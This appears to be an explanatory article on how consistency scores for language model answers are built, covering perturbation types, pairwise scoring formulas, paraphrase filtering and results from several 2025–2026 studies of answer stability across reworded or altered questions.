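# Consistency scores for language model answers: how they are computed and what they can show

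## What a consistency score is and how one is built

A consistency score is a number that measures how much the answers of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, agree with one another when someone changes the question. If the change should lead to a different answer, the score measures how far the answers change in the right way. Testers use these scores to find out how much a model's answers depend on the user's wording.

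Suppose a tester puts the question "When did the bridge open?" to a model in four different wordings and gets four answers:

- A: "It opened in 1932."
- B: "The bridge opened in 1932."
- C: "It opened in 1923."
- D: "1932"

A reader can easily tell that A, B and D agree and that C does not, but writing a rule that lets a program do the same is harder than it may seem. A and C are identical except for two swapped digits, while A and D agree but share only the year.

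### Why a new wording can bring a new answer

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each time calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next, given all the text so far, including the question. A reworded question is therefore a different input and may produce a different answer, even if any person would take it for the same question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers two conjectures about why this happens. Equivalent questions may fall in different regions of the model's internal representation and take different routes to an answer, so that the model can fail to retrieve a fact it holds. Models may also rely on surface patterns of phrasing picked up in training. The researchers ruled out chance by switching off the random element in how a model picks its words, and found that answers still changed with the wording.

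Rewording an instruction can change a small model's answer. In an experiment from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B was asked to count a list of ten items. It answered 14 under the original instruction, 8 under two rewordings and 10, the correct count, under two more. The researchers also measured the number that the model's internal state encoded at a late stage of processing. That number was 10 under one of the successful rewordings, but it was also 10 under the original instruction, where the model answered 14. So a model can give a wrong answer under one wording even when its internal state encoded the right one.

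Rewording questions can change a model's individual answers without changing its overall results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four recent models on 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living being first, but individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues found such changes when they tested the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model got 16.9% of the questions right in their original wording, and also 16.9% when they took the most frequent verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across all wordings. Yet the original verdict differed from the most frequent one for 23% of the questions. A score that compares answers question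 by question can detect these changes, which an accuracy figure misses.

### Testing without an answer key

The most direct way to test a model is to compare its answers with correct ones, which someone has to supply. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that this is impractical because failures can be rare and subtle, so a tester may need millions of inputs to feel confident, too many to label. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining whether a result is right.

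Their workaround, metamorphic testing, dates from 1998. The tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a tester can know that a number and its negative have the same square without knowing what that square is. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the procedure. The tester chooses a source input, derives a follow-up input from it, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

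Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, explain what such a check can prove. If two inputs are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related too, whatever those answers are. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If the two forecasts break that rule, at least one is wrong, although the check does not show which. Likewise, the bridge cannot have opened in both 1932 and 1923, so a tester who knows nothing about it still knows that the model has made a mistake. Agreement proves much less, since consistent answers can all be wrong.

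Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, then asked again with a paraphrase. GPT-4 changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment". Their program flagged the pair without having the correct answer for either version. But when they checked 937 flagged cases by hand, only about 60% were genuine faults. In others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. A flagged pair therefore shows that a model has erred only if the tester is right that the two questions were equivalent and the two answers conflicted.

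### Three kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a question, made to see how the answer responds. Testers use three main kinds.

A semantic perturbation, or rewording, changes the wording of a question but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. For example, "When did the bridge open?" becomes "Can you tell me when the bridge opened?"

A factual perturbation changes a fact in the question, so the right answer may change too. If the question is what year a bridge opened, and it includes the facts that a tunnel opened in 1930 and the bridge opened two years later, replacing 1930 with 1940 should change the answer from 1932 to 1942.

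A logical perturbation changes the logical form of the question, for instance by negating it, so that only some pairs of answers are logically compatible. A model that answers yes to "Is it true that the bridge opened in 1932?" is inconsistent if it also answers yes to "Is it false that the bridge opened in 1932?"

Researchers classify and name types of consistency differently. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) found little consensus on what consistency in a language model means, and proposed a taxonomy. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey, still found no agreed definition, and some of the definitions in use contradicted each other. The survey divides consistency into logical and informal types. Alongside semantic consistency, it lists negational consistency (opposite texts should get opposite verdicts), symmetric consistency (swapping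 two input texts should not change the verdict) and transitive consistency (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). The informal types include moral consistency, which means keeping the same moral values across situations.

"Factual consistency" is the term most likely to mislead. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses it to mean that a model names the same fact when the query is paraphrased. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) uses it to mean that a model presents the same facts to users with different personal backgrounds. *TRUE* (2022) uses it to mean that a text, such as a summary, agrees with its source text. None of these definitions involves changing a fact in the question, so a factual consistency score may not involve factual perturbations.

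### The four parts of a score

Every consistency score has four parts: a set of perturbed questions, an expected relation, an indicator, and a rule for combining the comparisons. All four are easy to see in the score that Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) published in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*.

Their set consists of 40 cybersecurity questions, of which 33 are requests for information and seven are situations in which the model must say what to do. Their definition of consistency covers prompts with equivalent meanings, but their algorithm sends the identical prompt several times, so the score measures variation from run to run. A model that always returns the same text for the same prompt gets a perfect score, and they set aside one such model, Bloom, as uninformative.

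The expected relation defines what the answer to the perturbed question should be, given the answer to the original. It can be the same answer, a specified new one, or any answer that logic allows. When a question is repeated or reworded, the answer should stay the same, and testers often don't state this. For other perturbations, they have to state the expected relation. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) describes the BECEL test sets as containing negated, paraphrased and swapped versions of each input, with separate target labels for the negated and swapped versions.

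*CAPE* (2025), a study of how models respond to personality questionnaires, shows why a consistency score needs to specify how two answers should relate. It used 38 pairs of items that should get similar ratings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs that should get opposite ratings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models handled the similar pairs well but struggled with the opposite ones. A score that counted similar ratings as consistent for every pair would have treated many of those failures as successes.

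The indicator is the rule that compares two answers and returns a number or a yes or no. The simplest indicator is exact match, which returns yes only if the answers are identical. The Jaccard index divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both sets. The items may be the words of the two answers. Other indicators compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

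The choice of indicator partly determines which differences between responses a score detects. *ConsistencyAI* uses cosine similarity to compare the overall meaning of two responses and a Jaccard index to compare the names they mention. The Jaccard index is more sensitive to which facts a response cites. Patwardhan and colleagues use four indicators: the Jaccard index, cosine similarity and two measures that compare the order of characters.

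The last part is the combining rule, and theirs has several layers. Each indicator has a cutoff, and a pair of answers passes if it reaches the cutoff on a chosen number of the four indicators. A question counts as consistent if 80% of its pairs pass, which for five repetitions means eight pairs out of ten. The model counts as consistent if 80% of its questions do. On the information questions, with the most lenient cutoffs, most models passed when pairs had to reach the cutoff on one, two or three indicators. When the same answers had to reach it on all four, no model passed.

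### The general formula

Most scores for reworded questions are versions of one formula, the share of answer pairs whose distance is within a cutoff. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, state it for agents, meaning language models equipped with instructions, memory or tools, but it applies equally to a model on its own. In simpler notation than theirs, each question first gets a score $s_m$, and the overall score $S$ is the average of these:

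$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{j<k} \mathbf{1}\{ d(a_{m,j},\, a_{m,k}) \leq \delta \}}{K_m(K_m-1)/2}, \qquad S = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_M}{M}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $S$ is the score of the whole system and $s_m$ the score for question $m$ alone, both between 0 and 1.
- $M$ is the number of different questions, and $m$ numbers them.
- $K_m$ is the number of versions of question $m$, and $j$ and $k$ number two different versions. The condition $j<k$ makes the sum take each pair once.
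- $a_{m,j}$ is the answer to version $j$ of question $m$.
- $d$ is a distance between two answers, larger when they are less alike. With embeddings it can be 1 minus the cosine similarity.
- $\delta$ is the cutoff, the largest distance at which two answers still count as consistent.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not.
- $K_m(K_m-1)/2$ is the number of different pairs among $K_m$ answers.

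The bridge example has one question with four versions, so $M = 1$, $K_1 = 4$ and there are six pairs. If the indicator matches a reader's judgment, the pairs AB, AD and BD pass, while AC, BC and CD fail. The score is 3/6, or 0.5, even though three of the four answers agree, because every pair that includes C fails. With exact match on the raw text, the score falls to 0 because no two answers are identical. If the tester adds a second question on which all pairs pass, the score based on the reader's judgment rises to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

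Perrier and Bennett leave both $d$ and $\delta$ open, and mention options from plain string matching to a program that detects contradictions. They also describe "consistent" as either non-contradictory or equivalent in meaning, which are different standards. For example, "It opened in 1932" and "I do not know when it opened" do not contradict each other, but they are not equivalent. A tester has to choose which standard the distance should measure before interpreting the score.

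This formula covers only the case where the answer should stay the same. For factual and logical perturbations, the condition in the braces must instead test whether the two answers satisfy the expected relation. Cho and colleagues write the general requirement as $\mathcal{R}_i \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o$, meaning that whenever the input relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the questions, the output relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ should hold between the answers.

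### From single words to free text

The pairwise measure goes back to *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which compared the single words that models such as BERT used to fill in a blank. Given "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ...", a consistent model should name the same network both times. BERT-large gave matching words for 61% of pairs. A baseline that always named the most common answer scored 100% for consistency, with an accuracy of 23%. Testing for identical answers was workable because every answer was one word from a fixed list of candidates. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) extended the measure to free text by keeping the average over pairs but replacing the equality test with an agreement function, which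 can be any method of judging whether two texts mean the same. A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), shows why this is needed with the answers "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which agree without sharing a word. Raj and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that any error in the agreement function becomes an error in the score.

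## Rewording questions without changing what they ask

If a rewording changes what a question asks, a model can look inconsistent even though all of its answers are right. Suppose builders finished the bridge in 1931 and it opened in 1932. A tester takes "When did the bridge open?" and adds three rewordings:

- "What year did the bridge open?"
- "Can you tell me when the bridge opened?"
- "In what year did builders finish the bridge?"

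A model that answers all four questions correctly gives 1932 for the first three and 1931 for the last. Three of the six pairs of answers disagree, so its score is 0.5, the same as that of a model that gets the opening date wrong once.

Researchers call such a change meaning drift. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives another example: "8 days" cannot be reworded as "72 hours", because 8 days is 192 hours. To avoid drift, testers generate candidate rewordings, discard near-copies, test whether the rest mean the same as the original, and have people check a sample.

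### Generating candidates

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) reworded factual questions by hand for *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. This is impractical for large tests. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) needed about 265,000 rewordings for *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, so they had a language model write them, as most testers now do.

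The instructions to that model determine how varied the rewordings are. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a different hint each time. Some hints asked for a change in structure, such as reordering clauses, using synonyms or switching between active and passive. Others asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. For math problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used stricter instructions to keep every number and formula and not to add or remove conditions or units.

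Some candidate rewordings are incomplete. An audit of 400 rewordings in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found six that stopped mid-sentence. All six came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which had the longest questions in the test.

### Discarding near-copies

A model will usually answer a near-copy of a question as it answered the original, so near-copies test very little and raise the score. The same audit found eight questions with identical rewordings, and each got a perfect score. If a set of 50 questions contains eight like that and the other 42 average 0.70, the overall score is 0.748.

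Faghih and colleagues removed near-copies by counting words. They divided the number of words that two questions share by the length of the shorter question, and kept a rewording only if the result was below 0.8. Applied to "When did the bridge open?", which has five words, the rule gives these results:

| Rewording | Shared words | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge first open? | 5 | 1.0 | discard |
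| What year did the bridge open? | 4 | 0.8 | discard |
| Can you tell me when the bridge opened? | 3 | 0.6 | keep |
| In what year did builders finish the bridge? | 3 | 0.6 | keep |

The rule discards a good rewording in the second row and keeps one that changes the question's meaning in the last row, because word overlap only measures how much the wording changed.

Making rewordings more varied can also change what a question asks. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models that reword questions. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time but scored only 0.48 for diversity, a measure of how much the rewordings of a question differ from one another. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did well on both, with 96.4% and 0.88.

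### Testing for the same meaning

One common test uses an entailment model, a classifier that says whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. (Testers also use these models to compare answers.) The test has to run in both directions. Consider two math problems:

- "Tom has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many does he have?"
- "Tom has 5 apples, buys 3 more and gives half of them away. How many does he have?"

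The second problem implies everything the first states about Tom, but it adds a fact that the first does not imply. The answers are 8 and 4. A test that only checks whether the original follows from the rewording could accept this pair, while a test in both directions should reject it. Faghih and colleagues required a score of 0.75 from the entailment model in each direction.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested only one direction, requiring the original to follow from the new version. This test suits perturbations that insert irrelevant sentences, which Golsefid also used, because the longer text cannot follow from the shorter one. It is a weaker check for plain rewordings, so Golsefid combined it with two others. A program checked that the numbers needed for the answer were still there, and a language model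 judged whether the meaning was the same.

Checking numbers is easy but crude. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* accepted a rewording only if it contained exactly the same numbers as the original. That rule would reject "half an hour" as a replacement for "30 minutes", which Thakur and colleagues accept. It would also fail to catch the change in the apple problem, because both versions contain only the numbers 5 and 3.

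When a language model judges whether a rewording keeps a question's meaning, the result depends on what the tester asks it. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the original and reworded questions had the same meaning and assumptions and could replace each other. Thakur and colleagues asked whether someone who saw only the new version would reach the same answer. This second standard is looser, since it allows a math problem to be recast for an artist or a chef. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, two judges separately rated whether each rewording was equivalent, kept the task's constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. A rewording had to pass every test with both judges, and 262 of 285 did.

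### Having people check a sample

Automatic filters make mistakes, and people have to check the results to find out how many. Raj and colleagues filtered their rewordings with a model trained to detect paraphrases, then removed the remaining bad ones by hand. Faghih and colleagues had five people judge whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Their judgments agreed with the filters on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder math problems), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. The studies by Lunardi, Thakur and Golsefid did not include a human check.

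Even a small error rate matters when each question has many rewordings. If 5% of rewordings change what the question asks, independently of one another, a set of eight contains at least one such error 34% of the time ($1 - 0.95^8$). At 7.6%, the rate of disagreement on GSM8K, that rises to 47%. The real effect is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster in the same questions and don't always change the answer.

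How much a drifted rewording lowers the score also depends on how the tester combines the comparisons. Suppose a model correctly answers a question and eight rewordings of it, but one rewording has drifted in meaning and so has a different correct answer. Of the 36 pairs of answers, 28 agree, which gives a pairwise score of 0.78. If the tester counts a question as consistent only when all nine answers agree, the model scores 0 on this question.

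### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

In a study published in July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Four models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini). The other nine were open models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters). Newer and stronger models already existed when the study came out, so its results are for an older generation.

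On the two factual benchmarks, a panel of four language models labeled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the math benchmarks, the researchers compared the final answers with the answer key, treating forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

Accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points when the researchers averaged over all wordings, and never by more than 7.3. Individual questions changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings. Up to 47% of rewording sets contained at least two different labels. Both maximums came from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, but larger models were affected too. These are the results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 1.7B, with accuracy based on the most common label:

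| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions whose label changed | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | −3.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | −0.5 | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
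| Qwen-3 1.7B, GSM8K | −1.7 | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | 11.9% | 21.5% |

Larger models were generally more stable. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering also improved stability on average. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the share of questions whose label changed for four of the six model sizes. For the largest model, the share rose from 15.0% to 20.5%.

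### How errors cancel out

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show how gains can offset losses. The model answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers instead used each question's most common label across wordings, about 45 of those were no longer correct, while about 46 others became correct. The net gain was one question, or 0.1 points, although about 91 questions had switched.

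The label changed for about 145 questions in total, so besides those 91, roughly 54 must have moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. Nearly all of Qwen-3 1.7B's changes on SimpleQA were of this kind, as it got only about 1% of the questions right. Depending on the wording, it either guessed wrongly or declined to answer. This counts as inconsistency only if the tester treats "I don't know" as a different answer from a wrong one.

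The same pattern appears in other kinds of tests. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed the answer on 8–23% of items.

### How much was due to the filters

Some of the measured inconsistency came from imperfect rewordings. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a second model judge and kept only the rewordings both judges accepted. Agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of questions whose label changed fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen-3 0.6B. The researchers concluded that their findings did not depend on how strict the filter was. That holds for the weaker models, but the stricter filter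 roughly halved the effect for GPT-4.1-Mini.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions right, but only 89.7% on average across all wordings. When each question was scored by its most common label, the model got 93.6%. So the extra errors were usually on a minority of a question's wordings, as would happen if a few of them were faulty. A few valid but unusually difficult wordings would produce the same figures.

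Chance does not explain most of the changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared rewording a question with asking it again, using four models and three benchmarks. The comparison was part of *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up that covered more than twenty models, including the newer GPT-5.4-Mini. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. People agreed with the filters on 97–98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked for this study.

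### Why other studies got different figures

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each question had five rewordings, and the models had to pick one of four options. On average, a model chose the same option for all six versions of 70–85% of questions. That looks more consistent than the results from Faghih's team, but the two studies measured different things:

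- The 70–85% is an average over models, while the 47% of sets with conflicting labels is the worst result for any one model.
- A model choosing from four options has fewer ways to vary than one writing its own answer.
- Two different wrong options counted as a change, but two different wrong answers to a SimpleQA question would both have the label "incorrect".
- Some of the 34 models did no better than guessing, and the researchers suggest that weak models may repeat the same option whatever the wording.

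Consistency scores also depend on the number of rewordings. When Lunardi's team added rewordings one at a time, the share of questions that got the same answer for every wording fell at each step. They took this as a sign that the rewordings were varied but still faithful to the original. The evidence for this is weak, because rewordings that changed the meaning would also make the share fall.

Rewording lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions of older benchmarks during training, although the correlation with a benchmark's age was not statistically significant. Memorized questions cannot be the whole explanation, because Faghih's team also found offsetting gains, and a model that relied only on memory would not do better on new wordings.

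Golsefid found much smaller effects. A language model generated 5,673 candidate variants of 100 GSM8K problems, covering seven kinds of perturbation, and 4,473 passed the checks. Of these, 573 were rewordings. A program graded each one by how much of the text had changed, rather than by how much the generator was supposed to change. With larger changes given more weight, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98.0% on the original problems to 96.5% on the rewordings, and that of the small model phi4-mini fell from 72.3% to 68.5%. These are overall accuracy figures, so gains and losses on individual questions could have canceled out.

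Thakur and colleagues found much less consistency on the same benchmark. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of their 500 GSM8K problems in the original wording, but got every wording right for only 38.2%. This is partly because they used an average of about 20 variations per problem across their benchmarks. A model with a 95% chance of getting each wording right, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Their variations also went well beyond ordinary rewording, such as adding a persona or turning a problem into a series of questions. When they used different models to write, check and grade the variations, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, but the ranking of the models by fragility barely changed.

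### Natural and searched-for rewordings

All the rewordings so far are natural in the sense that nobody chose them based on how the tested model answered. A tester can also search for rewordings that make a model fail, which measures something different. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 5% of the reasonable wordings of every question. A random sample of wordings would put its accuracy at about 95%, but a perfect search would find a failure for every question and put it at 0%.

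Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to do such a search. In the first stage, they rewarded it for rewordings that kept the meaning and differed from one another. In the second, they added a reward whenever a rewording led a question-answering model to a wrong answer. A rewording earned nothing if a judge model decided that it changed the meaning. They then tested other models on questions those models had answered correctly in the original wording.

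Three of those models also appear in the study by Faghih's team, which allows a rough comparison on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Natural: at least one rewording not correct | Searched-for: a single rewording fails | Searched-for: at least one of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 42% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 50% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 53% | 49.8% | 87.1% |

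One rewording found by search caused about as many failures as a whole set of natural rewordings. The search does not explain all of the difference between the two kinds of rewording, because the two studies also used different prompts and grading methods.

Much of the effect came from the instructions rather than the training. Yu and colleagues instructed every rewording model to expose weaknesses, and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. With these instructions and one rewording per question, DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training for the task, made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of questions, more than the specially trained model did.

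Searching also makes drift more of a problem, because a drifted rewording is an easy way to get a "wrong" answer. Suppose 5% of the rewordings that pass the filter have drifted and always change the answer, while 10% of the sound ones make the model fail. Out of 100 rewordings, that gives 5 false failures and 9.5 real ones, so about a third of the apparent failures are false. A search that rewards failures tends to raise that share. Yu's study used the same judge model, DeepSeek-V3, to help train the search and then to check its results. The judge accepted 87.5% of the first rewordings it checked for each TruthfulQA question, while people who checked a sample of 100 questions accepted 83%.

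GPT-5 held up much better than the smaller models. On TruthfulQA, it failed on 6.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly when the search supplied one rewording of each. With five rewordings of each question, at least one made it fail on 14.6%. But Yu and colleagues trained their search against Qwen2.5-3B, so a search trained against GPT-5 might find more failures.

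## Changing facts or logical form, and stating which answer should follow

Answers should be as similar as possible when a tester only rewords a question, but if the tester changes the question's meaning, similar answers can be a sign of failure.

Suppose a bridge charges $4 per car plus $1 for each passenger. A tester asks two models what a car with three passengers pays, then asks again about a car with five. The right answers are $7 and $9. The first model replies "The toll is $7" both times. The second replies "The toll is $7" and then "The toll is $9". Exact match and the Jaccard index both score the first model higher, even though it missed the change. Exact match gives the first model 1 and the second 0. The Jaccard index, applied to words, gives them 1 and 0.6, because the second model's answers share three of their five distinct words.

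Negation causes the same problem, since a model that accepts both a statement and its negation contradicts itself with two identical answers.

A more sophisticated indicator cannot fix this, because the two answers alone don't show whether they should differ. That depends on the perturbation, so the tester has to state the expected relation, preferably before seeing the answers. Afterwards it is easy to explain away an unexpected pair of answers, for instance by deciding that the two extra passengers might be children who travel free.

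| Perturbation | Expected relation | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Same answer | Pass if the answers match |
| Change a fact that does not affect the answer | Same answer | Pass if the answers match |
| Change a fact that affects the answer | A stated new answer | Pass if the second answer is the stated one |
| Negate a true-or-false statement | Opposite answer | Pass if one answer is "true" and the other "false" |
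| Swap the two things in a symmetric relation | Same answer | Pass if the answers match |
| Ask about something that follows from the first statement (implication) | "True" if the first answer was "true", otherwise either | Fail only on "true" then "false" |
| Ask about A and B, then B and C, then A and C (transitivity) | "True" for A and C if both earlier answers were "true", otherwise either | Fail only on "true", "true", "false" |

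### Changing one number

Even for the toll question, a tester can state the expected relation more or less strictly. The loosest rule is that the second answer must differ from the first. A stricter one is that it must be exactly $2 higher, because there are two more passengers at $1 each. The strictest is that it must be $9. Here is how four pairs of answers fare:

| Answers | Must differ | Must be $2 higher | Must be $9 |
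|---|---|---|---|
| $7, then $7 | fail | fail | fail |
| $7, then $8 | pass | fail | fail |
| $6, then $8 | pass | pass | fail |
| $7, then $9 | pass | pass | pass |

A model that misread the car toll as $3 would give the answers in the third row. It would handle the change correctly but get both answers wrong. These answers pass the $2 rule, which a tester can apply without knowing the right answer to either question, as in the metamorphic testing described earlier. The $9 rule is an accuracy test on a new question.

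Another weakness of the loosest rule is that a model that gave a random number every time would nearly always pass it. Testers can guard against this by also changing facts that should make no difference, such as the color of the car, and checking that the answer stays the same.

### Editing a question until another option is correct

The toll example is easy because the tester can calculate how the answer should change, which isn't possible for most questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions and deciding in advance which option the edit should make correct. In two of their twelve tests, a model first edits a question and then answers its own edited version in a separate prompt.

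In the None of the Above test, the model has to change the question so that every original option becomes wrong, and add a "none of the above" option. For example, "What is 3 + 5?" with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11 can become "What is 3 + 15?" In the Previous Answer test, the options stay the same, and the model has to change the question so that the correct answer is the option just before the old one. If the options are London, Paris, Madrid and Berlin, "What is the capital of France?" can become "What is the capital of England?"

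A question counted only if the model answered the original version correctly, which ruled out 13% of cases, and named a single concept that the question relied on, which ruled out 15%. For None of the Above cases, the extra option also had to make sense, and a model judged that it would not in a quarter of them. One such question asked which of three books was leftmost, and its options already named all three.

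A model that guesses will pick the intended option 20% of the time when there are five options and 25% when there are four. To make the tests comparable, the researchers rescaled each pass rate so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{chance rate}}{1 - \text{chance rate}}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 77% of the time, which gives (0.77 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.71. These are the corrected rates for four of the ten models:

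| Model | None of the Above | Previous Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

These are low scores for models that had all answered the original questions correctly. GPT-5.2's score of 0.13 means it chose the intended option about 30% of the time. By contrast, when the ten models had to give an example of a concept and then judge whether the example was valid, their average corrected rate was 0.89.

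The standard errors in the table range from 0.15 to 0.21, which implies only about a dozen scored questions for each model on each test. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 on None of the Above is probably real, but most of the other differences could be due to chance.

When a model failed, it is also unclear whether it edited the question well and answered it badly, or left one of the old options correct and then rightly chose it, which the test would mark as a failure. Mancoridis and Hitzig had another model audit 200 outputs from across their tests, and it passed 163. They reviewed 20 of the 200 by hand, half of which the audit had flagged, and found that all 20 had followed the instructions. But the audit covered only format and explicitly excluded whether an edit had achieved its purpose. A tester who wants to measure how well a model responds to changed facts should have someone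 else check the edited questions first.

### Changing the facts but keeping the answer

The opposite approach is to change the facts without changing the answer. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns a math problem about a plague that infects people into one about a rumor that spreads, with the same numbers and calculation. The answer should stay the same, as it should after a rewording, but the new problem describes a different situation. Testers can therefore produce new problems without working out new answers, which helps when models may have seen the old problems in training.

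Singh and colleagues generated the new problems in two ways. In one, a language model was given a question and its answer and wrote a new question that needed the same calculation. In the other, it kept all the numbers and changed the setting. A program checked that the numbers matched, and a model judge checked the quality. The researchers discarded any problem too similar to the original or to one they had already kept. Finally, two people reviewed every remaining problem and found fewer than 3% inadequate.

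Fourteen model configurations each attempted every problem at least five times. The effect of rewording GSM8K problems ranged from a 1.0-point gain in accuracy to a 2.5-point loss. Changing the story lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 6.8 points, and each model did worse on new stories than on rewordings.

The losses grew when the researchers changed the stories of problems that others had already altered. They used GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and GSM-Plus, which makes a wider range of changes, such as adding irrelevant information. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, compared with the original GSM8K:

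| Model | New story only | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic with new story | GSM-Plus | GSM-Plus with new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −4.7 | −2.2 | −11.3 | −6.0 | −18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 | −5.8 | −13.1 |

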